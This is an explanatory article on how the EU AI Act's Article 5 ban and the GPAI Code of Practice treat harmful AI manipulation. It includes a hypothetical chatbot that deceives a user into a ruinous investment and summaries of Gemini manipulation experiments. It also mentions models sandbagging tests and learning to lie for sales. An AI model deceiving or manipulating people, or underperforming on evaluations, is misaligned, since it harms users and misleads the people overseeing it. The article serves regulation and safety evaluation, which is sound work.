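# Harmful manipulation under the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

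## The two EU rules on AI manipulation and whom each binds

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its provisions have begun to apply in stages. Two of them deal with manipulation, which here means steering what people do or believe in ways that bypass their judgement. Article 5 bans AI systems that manipulate people into significant harm. Article 55 requires the companies behind the most advanced AI models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and a Code of Practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to do so. Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter must always assess four risks: harmful manipulation; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyber offence; and loss of control over AI.

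The ban and the Code are easy to confuse because both use the language of deception and persuasion. The ban concerns particular products and practices, and an authority applies it by examining whether a chatbot or an app manipulates people harmfully. The Code sets out a process in which a company investigates, before releasing a model, what the model could do to people at scale, and reports its findings to the regulator. A company could follow that process faithfully and still sell a product that violates the ban in Article 5.

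### Systems, models and the companies behind them

Article 5 applies to AI systems, which are products or services built on AI. Article 55 applies to general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can do a wide range of tasks and serve as a component of many different systems. For example, ChatGPT is an AI system, and the GPT models that run it are GPAI models.

A provider develops a model or system and puts it on the market, and a deployer uses a system professionally. Suppose a start-up licenses a GPT model, builds a sales assistant on it and sells the assistant to a chain of gyms. OpenAI is the provider of the model, the start-up is the provider of the system, and the gym chain is the deployer. Article 5 can apply to the start-up and the gym chain, while Article 55 applies only to OpenAI. The amended text of the Act, which the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) has set out, covers providers that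 place systems or models on the EU market, wherever they are based.

Most GPAI models fall outside Article 55, which covers only models "with systemic risk". Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of GPAI models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model into the products that others build on it.

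Under Article 51, a model counts as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission designates it as equivalent. Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The provider must then notify the Commission, but may argue that the model lacks such capabilities.

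The training-compute threshold is becoming outdated. In a statement printed with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025), the independent experts who chaired the drafting wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under these duties. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would cross the threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to update it. The threshold also suits manipulation poorly because training compute does not measure persuasiveness. A small model tuned to persuade could stay below the threshold and outside Article 55, although Article 5 would still apply to a harmful product built on the model.

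### Enforcers, fines and dates

| | Article 5 ban on manipulation | Article 55 and the Code's entry on harmful manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| What the rule covers | AI systems: placing them on the market, putting them into service or using them | GPAI models with systemic risk |
| Whom it binds | Providers and deployers | Providers of those models, whether or not they signed the Code |
| Must an authority show harm? | Yes: significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | No: the provider must assess and reduce the risk in advance |
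| Who enforces | The AI Office for systems built on the provider's own model and for very large platforms and search engines; national authorities for most others | The Commission, through its AI Office |
| Maximum fine | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
| Applies from | 2 February 2025 | 2 August 2025; for models already on the market by then, 2 August 2027 |
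| Enforceable from | Fines from 2 August 2025; AI Office powers over systems from 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |

These dates take account of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", which amended the Act in July 2026. The amendment is best known for postponing the duties for "high-risk" AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but it keeps the start date of the Article 5 manipulation ban at 2 February 2025 and does not change the clauses that set the dates for GPAI models. It also adds two bans to Article 5, which apply from 2 December 2026, on AI systems that "generate or manipulate" non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. In these bans, "manipulate" means altering pictures, so they do not concern the manipulation of people.

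The Omnibus did change who enforces Article 5. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises GPAI models, now has exclusive competence over an AI system when the same provider, or the same corporate group, developed both the system and its underlying model. This covers OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini app, while a national authority still supervises the start-up's sales assistant in the example above. The Office's exclusive competence has exceptions, including certain systems of law enforcement bodies and financial institutions. A national authority that suspects a breach by a company under the AI Office can ask the Office to act, and the Office must answer within four months.

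The AI Office can inspect premises, order access to these systems, accept binding commitments from a company instead of finding a breach, and impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a company fails to comply. It has five years to act, and if an infringement is continuing, the five years start when it ends. It is less clear whether the Office has enough staff to use these powers. The drafting chairs recommended in July 2025 that its safety unit grow to 100 staff, while the Omnibus promises the Office "adequate resources" without giving a number.

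Both ceilings on fines switch from a fixed sum to a percentage of turnover at a turnover of €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €700 million under Article 5 and €300 million under Article 55. The 7% ceiling for Article 5 very probably also applies when the AI Office is the enforcer. One clause of the Omnibus subjects the infringement of "any applicable provision" to the lower 3% ceiling in those cases, but the sentence before it carries over the Act's whole scale of penalties, including the special ceiling for Article 5.

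### What signing the Code changes

Article 55 requires every provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model against theft and tampering. The Code sets out a detailed way to meet these duties, but signing it is voluntary. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may demonstrate compliance through other appropriate methods. A company that does so must persuade the Commission that its method is adequate.

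A signatory gets a common benchmark in return, and the Commission must take Code commitments into account when it sets a fine, but signing does not give a company immunity. The drafters stated from the second draft onward that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, and the Omnibus recitals state that codes of practice do not grant a presumption of conformity. The Act reserves that presumption for formal European standards. A company that follows such a standard counts as compliant until someone shows otherwise. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve the Code by a binding act. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result.

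The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last covers harmful manipulation. By August 2025, when the GPAI duties began to apply, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and some smaller firms had signed all three. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it took on the same commitments on manipulation as the companies that signed all three. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act.

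Article 55 still binds Meta, even though it refused to sign the Code. But the Code's list of four risks does not, so Meta could try to argue from Article 3(65) that manipulation is not a systemic risk of its models, for instance because weaker models persuade people just as well. Signatories can't use that argument to avoid assessing harmful manipulation, because the Code requires the assessment whether or not they agree that it is a systemic risk.

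### How manipulation came onto the list

Independent experts wrote the Code in three public drafts and a final version, and the entry on manipulation changed every time.

The first draft of the Code of Practice appeared on 14 November 2024. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, it listed six systemic risks, including "the facilitation of large-scale persuasion and manipulation". Another firm, Gilbert + Tobin, reported the draft's examples of this risk as election interference, loss of trust in the media, and the homogenisation or oversimplification of knowledge. The category was very broad, because persuasion is a normal part of politics and advertising, and a chatbot could homogenise knowledge without anyone trying to mislead.

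Five weeks later, the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) narrowed the entry to "large-scale, harmful manipulation", with risks to fundamental rights or democratic values. It moved persuasion from the title to a separate list of model capabilities, which it said were not risks in themselves. Election interference remained an example, alongside coordinated campaigns that distort public discourse. Under the draft, signatories would have to treat five selected risks as systemic, including manipulation and large-scale illegal discrimination. They would commit only to "considering" a longer list that covered privacy, other fundamental rights and democratic processes.

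The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published in March, rebuilt the entry around Article 5. It defined harmful manipulation as the targeted distortion of people's behaviour, especially over several turns of conversation, so that they "take a decision that they would not have otherwise taken", with significant harm on a large scale. Under the draft, the risk exists unless the provider can rule out, without reasonable doubt, that a system built on the model could use the techniques described in the Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices. Hardly any capable language model could pass this test. But the entry also became narrower. It covered behaviour and decisions but no longer mentioned beliefs, public discourse or elections.

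In late March 2025 a group of members of the European Parliament (MEPs) who had helped negotiate the AI Act protested against this draft in a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. They said the draft had made it voluntary to assess and mitigate risks to fundamental rights and democracy. Assessing and mitigating harmful manipulation was still mandatory, because it remained one of the selected risks, which now numbered four.

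The text of the draft largely supports the MEPs' account. Large-scale illegal discrimination was no longer on the compulsory list. Signatories had previously committed to considering the risks on a longer list, but the draft listed these only "for potential consideration", with risks to democratic processes as an example. Since the manipulation entry no longer mentioned elections, a provider could have read election interference as partly optional too. The drafters argued that several of these risks were serious but better handled by other laws, such as the EU's data protection rules and its Digital Services Act, and that providers would have to document which risks they had selected. The argument about other laws works well for privacy but less well for elections, because the Digital Services Act regulates online platforms and search engines, and a company that only develops models may run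 neither.

The final Code of 10 July 2025 partly met the objection. Signatories must now list possible systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, and determine which of them their model poses, though the outcome still depends on the provider's judgement. The experts also dropped the link to Article 5 and rewrote the manipulation entry again. It now covers the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through deception, persuasion or individually tailored messages aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. The new wording restores beliefs and an explicit reference to democratic processes. It no longer requires that someone take a decision they would otherwise not have taken, so a campaign that shifts what millions of people think can fall within the entry before anyone acts on it.

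The European Partnership for Democracy (2025) still found the final wording too abstract and asked for a list of concrete electoral threats, such as deepfake messages and synthetic voice calls that discourage people from voting. The Code leaves each signatory to work out such scenarios itself. OpenAI, a signatory, removed persuasion from its own list of tracked risks in April 2025, between the Code's third draft and its final text.

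## How to decide whether an AI system breaks the Article 5 ban

Article 5(1) deals with manipulation in two places. Point (a) bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to push people into harmful decisions, and point (b) bans systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of certain groups, such as children. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) (the Guidelines) are the main aid to applying both bans. They explain terms that the Act leaves undefined and give examples, but they are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what Article 5 means. The Commission advises authorities to interpret the bans narrowly, partly because they carry the Act's highest fines.

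An invented case shows how the test works. A company sells a companion chatbot in the EU, and an investment firm pays the company a commission for every customer the chatbot brings in. Anna, a healthy 45-year-old, has talked to the chatbot every day for two months. It tells her that it has found a safe fund, that nobody is paying for the recommendation, and that she must act before the weekend. The fund is very risky. Anna invests €10,000, a third of her savings, and loses all of it.

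### The test in Article 5(1)(a)

An authority has to establish four things:

1. A provider or deployer placed the AI system on the market, put it into service or used it.
2. The system deploys a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
3. The technique has the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. It does so by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", so that they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
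4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to that person, another person or a group, or is reasonably likely to.

The Commission also requires a plausible causal link between the technique, the distorted behaviour and the harm. The Act's wording implies this, but in its Guidelines the Commission connects the link to what the company could have foreseen and prevented.

Anna's company meets the first condition by selling the app in the EU. The second condition is that the app uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. A subliminal technique influences people without their noticing, for example through an image shown too briefly for them to notice. A purposefully manipulative technique is designed to steer people in a way that undermines their free choice, often by exploiting biases or psychological weaknesses. The Guidelines' example is a system that uses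 personal data to tailor highly persuasive messages to an individual. People may notice this kind of influence and still be unable to resist it. A deceptive technique presents false or misleading information, as when a chatbot imitates a relative's voice to run a scam.

The chatbot gave Anna false information about the commission and the risk, so it used a deceptive technique. If it had simply not mentioned the commission, the case would be harder, but an authority could argue that seemingly disinterested advice is misleading when the chatbot's owner profits from it. The chatbot may also have used a manipulative technique if it exploited Anna's attachment to it. The European Commission gives the example of a chatbot that exploits users' emotional dependency in advertisements to push them into harmful financial decisions.

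The ban can apply even if nobody at the company intended any of this. The Commission's original proposal covered only systems that used subliminal techniques "in order to" distort behaviour, and *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) read those words as requiring intent. The final text also covers techniques that merely have that effect. The Commission explains that a system can learn to manipulate from its training data, or because people rate manipulative answers highly during training. Suppose Anna's company rewarded its chatbot for every sale, and the chatbot learned that denying that there was a commission raised sales. The ban could apply even if no employee knew about the lie.

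The Commission judges whether a technique is "purposefully" manipulative by what it objectively aims to do, so a system's behaviour can meet this test even if nobody intended to manipulate. The Commission exempts merely incidental manipulation if the company took appropriate steps to prevent likely harm. A chatbot that "hallucinates" (makes up facts by accident) may also escape the ban if the provider warned users and built in safeguards, and if the system is not for sensitive areas such as health or elections.

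The third condition requires more than a minor influence. The Commission interprets "appreciably impairing" as substantially reducing someone's ability to decide freely and with the relevant information, including the options, risks and benefits. The test, borrowed from an EU consumer law called the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, is how the technique would affect an average member of the targeted group. If the manipulation is highly personalised, an authority can consider the effect on the individual instead. In one of the Guidelines' examples, a well-being chatbot encourages users to exercise excessively without rest or water, and some of them can be expected to follow its advice.

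Anna decided without knowing that the fund was risky or that her adviser's owner stood to profit. The authority must also ask whether she would have invested anyway. Her chat history might suggest not, for example by showing that she had never bought a fund and had twice refused this one. If she had chosen the fund before the chatbot mentioned it, the technique did not change her decision. The ban could still apply, however, if the company designed the chatbot to mislead customers like her. According to the Guidelines, an authority need not prove that the distortion has fully occurred, only that the system is likely or able to cause it. The Act's own wording, "thereby causing them to take a decision", is stricter, so a court might demand stronger proof.

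Significant harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. The Commission lists factors for judging it, including severity, the number of people affected, their vulnerability, and whether the harm lasts or can be undone. It contrasts serious injuries with bruises for physical harm, but sets no euro threshold for financial harm. Losing a third of one's savings would probably count. The harm only needs to be reasonably likely, so the company could have been in breach before the fund collapsed.

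The causal link depends largely on what the company could reasonably have foreseen. In the Guidelines' example, a provider can't foresee that a user will become depressed because of events in their private life. The company could have foreseen Anna's loss, because the chatbot called a risky fund safe and she lost her money through that risk. If the fund had been safe and a bank clerk had stolen her money, the link would be much weaker. On the original facts, the chatbot very probably breaks the ban in Article 5(1)(a).

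### How Article 5(1)(b) differs

Point (b) protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability or "specific social or economic situation". An authority has to show that the system exploits the vulnerability, with the objective or effect of materially distorting the person's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. It does not have to identify a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique, or show that the person's ability to make an informed decision was impaired. The Commission says the text omits the second requirement because such people are already less able to make informed decisions. One of the Commission's examples is an AI toy that gives children digital rewards for increasingly dangerous challenges, such as climbing furniture or handling sharp objects.

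The third category covers people in extreme poverty and members of ethnic or religious minorities, and can include temporary situations such as unemployment or heavy debt. It does not cover loneliness, which the Commission regards as something anyone may experience. If Anna's chatbot exploited her loneliness, an authority would have to rely on point (a).

Some systems could fall under either point (a) or point (b). The Commission advises applying point (b) if the system targets a protected group or aims to exploit its vulnerabilities, and point (a) if the manipulation would work regardless of those vulnerabilities.

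### Changing one fact at a time

If the chatbot had told Anna, before she decided, that its owner earned a commission and that she could lose everything, she could have weighed its advice as she would a salesperson's. The conversation would then probably count as lawful persuasion. A notice saying only that she was talking to an AI would not have the same effect, because the commission and the risk would remain hidden. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (Krook, 2025) even cites evidence that such labels can deepen users' trust in a system.

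A system can break the ban even with full disclosure, because the ban also covers influence that people recognise but can't resist. If the chatbot admitted the commission and then threatened to end the "relationship" unless Anna invested, an authority could still find that it had used a manipulative technique.

Now suppose that the chatbot hid the commission but Anna lost only €10. She has not suffered significant harm, but the authority must look beyond her loss because the ban also covers harm that the system is reasonably likely to cause to other people. If the same chatbot is likely to persuade other users to invest their savings, the company may still be in breach. If it sells only €10 products, the ban probably does not apply, though the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive might, because it does not require significant harm.

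Finally, suppose Anna has dementia. If the chatbot notices that she forgets earlier conversations and repeats its pitch until she agrees, it exploits her disability, and point (b) applies. The authority no longer needs to prove deception, and disclosing the commission would help the company much less, since Anna may not understand or remember the disclosure. A smaller loss might also be enough, because the European Commission accepts that harm can be significant for a vulnerable person even if it would not be for others. If the chatbot gives every user the same false pitch, point (a) still fits better, and the authority considers Anna's dementia when it assesses the harm.

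### Where the ban stops

The ban does not apply to lawful persuasion, which the Commission describes as open about its aims, accurate, and respectful of people's ability to choose. Informed consent can make even a subliminal technique acceptable. The Guidelines give the example of a language-learning system that openly uses such techniques on users who have freely agreed to them. The Commission also writes that persuasion benefits both sides, while manipulation often benefits only the manipulator. This is a poor test on its own, since an honest salesperson also wants to make money from the sale. It is usually more useful to ask what the person knew and whether they could refuse.

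Personalised advertising is not manipulative in itself. One of the Commission's examples of manipulative advertising is a system that secretly reads consumers' emotions to offer them higher-priced products when they are most likely to buy. Even such a system is banned only if it is at least reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Whether advertising is manipulative became a more pressing question in January 2026, when OpenAI decided to introduce advertising in ChatGPT. Goutbeek notes in *Who profits when AI earns your trust?* that more than 100 million Europeans use ChatGPT and that a significant share of them rely on it for emotional support or relationship advice. An advertisement that users can recognise would normally be lawful, but a paid recommendation that looks like friendly advice would resemble Anna's case.

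It is harder to decide whether the ban covers harms that are small for each person but large in total. If a chatbot tricks a million people out of €10 each, they lose €10 million between them. The Commission counts scale as a factor, but it also writes that the effects on individuals must always be "material and significant", which suggests that the ban does not apply. An authority could reply that Article 5(1)(a) mentions significant harm to a "group of persons", and that the million victims are such a group. The Commission prefers a narrow interpretation, so the authority would probably lose unless a court took a broader view.

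Election influence raises a similar problem. Suppose a chatbot tells voters the wrong polling date and thousands of them miss the election. It has deceived them and changed their behaviour, but they have suffered no obvious physical, psychological, financial or economic harm. The Commission mentions broader harm to society mainly as something that can compound these harms. The ban applies more clearly if a political chatbot incites violence against a minority, because physical harm is then likely. The Commission expects targeted political advertising to stay within lawful persuasion if it complies with the EU's regulation on political advertising. The Code's definition of harmful manipulation covers election influence more clearly because it includes the distortion of beliefs across large populations.

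### Criticism of the wording

Researchers criticised the wording of the ban before the Act was final. Zhong, O'Neill and Hoffmann (2023), in *Regulating AI*, objected that the European Parliament had added manipulative and deceptive techniques to the draft without defining them. They proposed that manipulation distorts how someone reasons, while deception gives them false information to reason from. By these definitions, the chatbot deceived Anna by calling the fund safe and may have manipulated her by rushing her to act before the weekend. Franklin, Moreira Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, also called for separate definitions and argued that the Act should protect people's preferences and beliefs as well as their behaviour.

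The Guidelines partly answer both papers. They define each kind of technique separately and treat interference with people's opinions and beliefs as a way of impairing their decisions. But changing someone's beliefs is not enough for a breach, because the Act also requires distorted behaviour and significant harm. Some of the definitions are also loose. The Commission lists misdirection as a subliminal technique, while Zhong and colleagues use "subliminal" for stimuli that people can't consciously perceive. They found no concrete evidence that AI had yet used subliminal techniques to manipulate people, and mixed evidence that such techniques work at all. So most real cases will probably involve manipulative or deceptive techniques.

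Krook doubts that the Act will prevent a chatbot from worsening a user's mental state over months through conversations that each seem harmless, even though the Act covers harm that accumulates. The Guidelines recognise that psychological harm can build up over time, and give the example of a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and may lead to suicidal behaviour. Such a case would still be difficult to prove, because an authority would have to separate the chatbot's influence from everything else in the user's life, and the Commission excludes harm from outside factors that the company could not foresee or control.

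*Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), which a law clinic at Sciences Po in Paris produced with the European consumer organisation BEUC, gives the most detailed criticism of the Guidelines themselves. The clinic argues that AI companions break point (a) because of how they are designed, and may also break point (b). But it expects the unclear terms and the threshold of significant harm to limit the ban in practice. It also objects that point (b) leaves out lonely and grieving people, whom it sees as the companions' main targets.

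AI companions do not inherently break the ban. The Commission accepts human-like companions that make users more engaged, as long as they are not reasonably likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency. The clinic is right that this permits some manipulation below the threshold. Its summary says the threshold often excludes psychological harm, but the Guidelines expressly include it. However, the Guidelines' main example of psychological harm involves suicidal behaviour and danger to others, so it is unclear how an authority should treat the case of a user who becomes dependent and withdrawn but is in no physical danger.

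### The 2026 review and the enforcement record

The Commission must review the list of prohibited practices every year. Its first review, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), was published in May 2026 and called for no changes to the manipulation bans. Most member states that took part in the consultation saw no need to amend the list, and only slightly more than 10% of the 547 respondents to a public consultation proposed new bans. The Commission also examined 3,791 AI incidents reported between January 2024 and May 2025 and judged about 30% relevant enough to analyse closely. Roughly two thirds of these either fell under Article 5 or raised the question of whether they should. The incidents came mostly from media reports around the world, so they are a weak guide to how often companies break the ban in Europe.

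The Commission concluded that the bans already cover the most harmful "dark patterns" (designs that trick or pressure users) and addictive designs. It found that they may also cover the most harmful self-help chatbots, and decided to monitor AI companions more closely. AI-assisted scams can also break the ban if they cause significant financial harm, and the Commission wants to see how member states interpret that threshold. It said the ban may also cover political disinformation if all the ban's conditions are met. But it acknowledged that it had too little practical experience to judge how well the bans work.

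In its review, the Commission found only one gap, which concerned sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material. Its Guidelines had used systems that generate such abuse material as an example of serious harm under point (b), but in the review it concluded that neither point covers these systems, because they do not manipulate the victims into harmful behaviour. The Omnibus's two new bans now cover them. The ban on intimate deepfakes depends on whether the person depicted gave consent, according to the text quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026).

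No complaint, finding or fine under point (a) or (b) was publicly known by early December 2026. The AI Office treats complaints as confidential, so there may be some that haven't been made public. People can complain through the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, but only about systems under the Office's exclusive competence. If Anna's company built its chatbot on another company's model, she would normally have to complain to a national authority.

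The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reported that in March the Commission's list had contact points for only eight of the 27 member states. In August the Danish newspaper B.T. reported that Denmark had still not designated a national supervisor (*EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler*, 2026).

In May 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million under laws other than the AI Act. According to BEUC, the violations included processing personal data without identifying a legal basis and failing to check users' ages adequately, so the authority did not have to decide whether Replika manipulated anyone.

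## How to assess a model for harmful manipulation under the Code

To assess a model for harmful manipulation, a signatory must work out who could use the model to mislead whom, test its effect on people, decide whether the risk is acceptable, and explain that decision to the AI Office.

### What the definition covers

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) refers in Appendix 1.4 to risks from "enabling" strategic distortion, so the model does not have to manipulate anyone on its own initiative. It is enough that the model would help a political campaign or a foreign intelligence service manipulate people. The Code does not define "strategic", but the word suggests someone pursuing a goal, so a chatbot that gets a polling date wrong by accident would probably not count.

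The Code's definition of harmful manipulation covers manipulation of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, so it doesn't cover a chatbot talking Anna into a bad investment. That could still violate Article 5, but under the Code it would matter mainly as a sign of what the model could do to many people. The definition also covers manipulation of a single finance minister or general, presumably because one distorted decision by such a person can harm a whole country.

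The definition covers deception and persuasion. The Code's glossary defines deception as model behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs, but it does not define persuasion. This is awkward because a model that convinces people with accurate facts also persuades them. The most sensible reading is that persuasion counts only when it distorts what people believe or do, and each signatory has to decide when it does.

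The definition gives special weight to conversations of several turns and to influence that people can't reasonably detect. In a conversation, a model can draw out a person's objections and answer them, so a test of single replies may underestimate its ability to manipulate. People who don't know that someone is trying to influence them have no reason to be on their guard, and opponents can't rebut messages they never see. Neither feature is required, so an openly AI-written campaign could still qualify as harmful manipulation.

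### From scenarios to an estimate of the risk

Measure 2.1 requires providers to assess harmful manipulation, and Measure 2.2 then requires them to develop scenarios in which the harm could happen. Suppose a company is about to release a new model. In one scenario, a lobby group buys access to the model and runs 200,000 chats with voters before a referendum, posing as a neutral advice service. In another, an official who is drafting sanctions relies on an assistant that a rival state has secretly instructed to favour one option.

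The company next gathers information that does not depend on its own model (Measure 3.1), such as research on persuasion, records of past incidents, and interviews with experts or with people the model might affect. The company uses this information to design its model evaluations (Measure 3.2), which must be at least state of the art and include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour.

Appendix 3 sets the standard for these evaluations. The results must be reproducible and a reasonable guide to what happens outside the laboratory. Testers must also elicit as much capability from the model as the people in the company's scenarios could. For the referendum scenario, they would have to give the model the instructions and software that a well-funded campaign would use. They must also guard against the model recognising the test and deliberately underperforming. Independent outside evaluators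 must run tests too, unless the company can't find qualified ones despite an early search, or the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a model that counts as a safe reference.

An evaluation might show how much a conversation changes people's views. To model the risk under Measure 3.3, the company would also have to estimate how many voters the lobby group could reach, how many would reply, how long the change in their views would last, and how close the vote would be. It then estimates the probability and severity of the harm (Measure 3.4). The Code allows a verbal rating such as "moderate" as well as figures.

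Measure 3.5 requires companies to keep monitoring a model after release. A company that builds its own chatbot on the model must monitor how the model behaves in that chatbot. It must also normally give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards.

### The rule that requires a tier

To decide whether a risk is acceptable, a signatory has to define risk tiers and compare the model with them. Measure 4.1 requires the tiers to be measurable and based on the model's capabilities, but the signatory may add other metrics, such as how often the model tries to manipulate people. There must be at least one tier that the model has not yet reached.

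A signatory may use criteria other than tiers for a risk it has identified itself, such as a risk to privacy, if tiers do not suit that risk. Samwald and colleagues exclude this option for the four specified risks. Since manipulation is one of the four, a signatory can't argue that it is too complicated to measure and offer a general policy against it instead. The signatory also needs tiers for manipulation because its safety framework must describe the safeguards it would need at each tier and estimate when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far.

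METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how hard such a tier is to write. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, based this template mainly on the Code. A model reaches the sample tier for cyber offence if it can solve, with 50% reliability, hacking challenges that would take a median expert eight hours. It reaches the CBRN tier if it significantly raises non-experts' chances of developing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons that could kill more than 100 people. Loss of control has two sample tiers. Under harmful manipulation, METR notes that a measurable tier belongs there but writes only "Risk tier: …".

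METR left other placeholders in the template, so the gap does not prove that a tier is impossible. But manipulation is harder to test than hacking, where a model either solves a challenge or fails. Whether a model can manipulate someone depends partly on that person and the subject, and a company can't ethically test whether its model could swing a real election.

### What Google DeepMind measured

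Researchers at Google DeepMind tried to measure manipulation directly in nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*). The studies covered public policy, finance and health, and had 10,101 participants, of whom 3,749 were in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India.

Participants first gave their view of a policy, divided an imaginary sum between two funds, or chose between two food supplements. About a third then read one-sided information cards. The rest chatted for at least five turns with Gemini, which had a hidden goal, such as steering them towards the riskier fund. The researchers told one version of Gemini to use specific manipulative techniques. They gave the other version the goal but no techniques, and told it not to deceive people or invent facts.

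Afterwards, participants gave their view again and made choices that seemed to involve real money. They could donate part of their bonus to a campaign group, invest a bonus in their chosen funds, or give up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The group, funds and supplements were fictitious.

The table gives the share of participants who changed sides, among those who initially leaned against the position that the cards or Gemini promoted. The percentages are calculated from the participant counts that Akbulut and colleagues published.

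| Subject | Information cards | Gemini with a hidden goal only | Gemini told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Gemini had its largest effect in finance. People who chatted with the version told to manipulate also had about 1.5 times the odds of investing their bonus, compared with those who read the cards (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 1.81). In policy and health, the effects on spending were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

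The health results show how much a model's measured effect can depend on the control group. The health cards looked like reviews from other users and changed more minds than the policy or finance cards did, which may partly explain why Gemini had so little effect beyond that of the cards. A company that defines a tier as an effect above a control group could make its model look safer by choosing a very persuasive control.

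Akbulut and colleagues also counted how often Gemini used any of eight manipulative techniques, including appeals to fear or guilt and false urgency. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of its responses contained at least one when it was told to manipulate, compared with 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal. Yet they found no significant difference between the two versions' effects on people's views of policy. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with smaller changes in belief, while attacking other groups and casting doubt on people's sources of information were associated with larger ones. These are correlations, and some may be due to chance because the researchers tested many of them without correcting for the number of tests.

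A usable tier probably needs measures of both manipulation attempts and their effects, because more attempts do not necessarily change more minds. A company that counted only attempts would rate the two versions of Gemini very differently, even though they changed about the same number of minds on policy. Measuring only changed minds could miss a model that manipulates often but badly. It would also count honest persuasion, because the study's measure of effect includes people whom Gemini convinced with good arguments.

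Even counting the attempts is difficult. The researchers used an AI model as a judge. It was right in about 95% of clear cases, but its accuracy against human raters fell to 57% on a set of difficult cases.

Results from one country may not hold in another. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the United Kingdom or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. No participants were in the EU, so a signatory relying on this study would still have to show that the results apply there. The study also covered only text conversations with one person at a time. It did not test whether Gemini could help someone produce propaganda, which the Code's definition includes, or how Gemini would affect a high-stakes decision-maker.

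### Other evidence on persuasion

Akbulut and colleagues cite large-scale experiments on political persuasion by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), who found that the factual richness of a model's answers affected its persuasiveness more than its size or whether it personalised its arguments. If that holds generally, a company can't assume that its largest model is its most persuasive, and a smaller model with the right training might reach a given tier before a larger one.

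The evidence on personalised targeting is mixed. Hackenburg and colleagues found only small effects, whereas Matz and colleagues (2024) found that messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive. The two teams defined personalisation differently, so a company should test the kind its own scenarios involve.

Benchmarks are cheaper than experiments with people because they score a model's answers to a fixed set of tasks or its conversations with simulated users. DarkBench checks for patterns such as flattery and tricks that keep users talking, and PersuSafety tests whether a model refuses unethical persuasion tasks. Akbulut and colleagues review this work and conclude that benchmarks are insufficient, since manipulation succeeds only if a real person changes their mind. Simulated users can also distort the results. When the team told Gemini to manipulate,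 64.5% of its responses to simulated users contained a manipulative technique, more than twice the rate with real participants.

This weakness matters because the Code exempts "similarly safe or safer" models from outside evaluation. To qualify, a model must score no higher than the reference model on quick benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. Two models could score the same on a manipulation benchmark and still affect people differently. The company must also have no other reasonable grounds to believe the new model is riskier, but it may not find such grounds without running an experiment.

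### A worked example of a tier

The figures in this example are invented. The company from the referendum scenario sets a tier for harmful manipulation, which a model reaches if talking to it shifts people's choices by at least 8 percentage points compared with a control group. The company recruits adults in several EU countries. Half talk to the model, which testers have set up as a skilled campaign would, and half read neutral material. The model shifts choices by 5 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 3 to 7.

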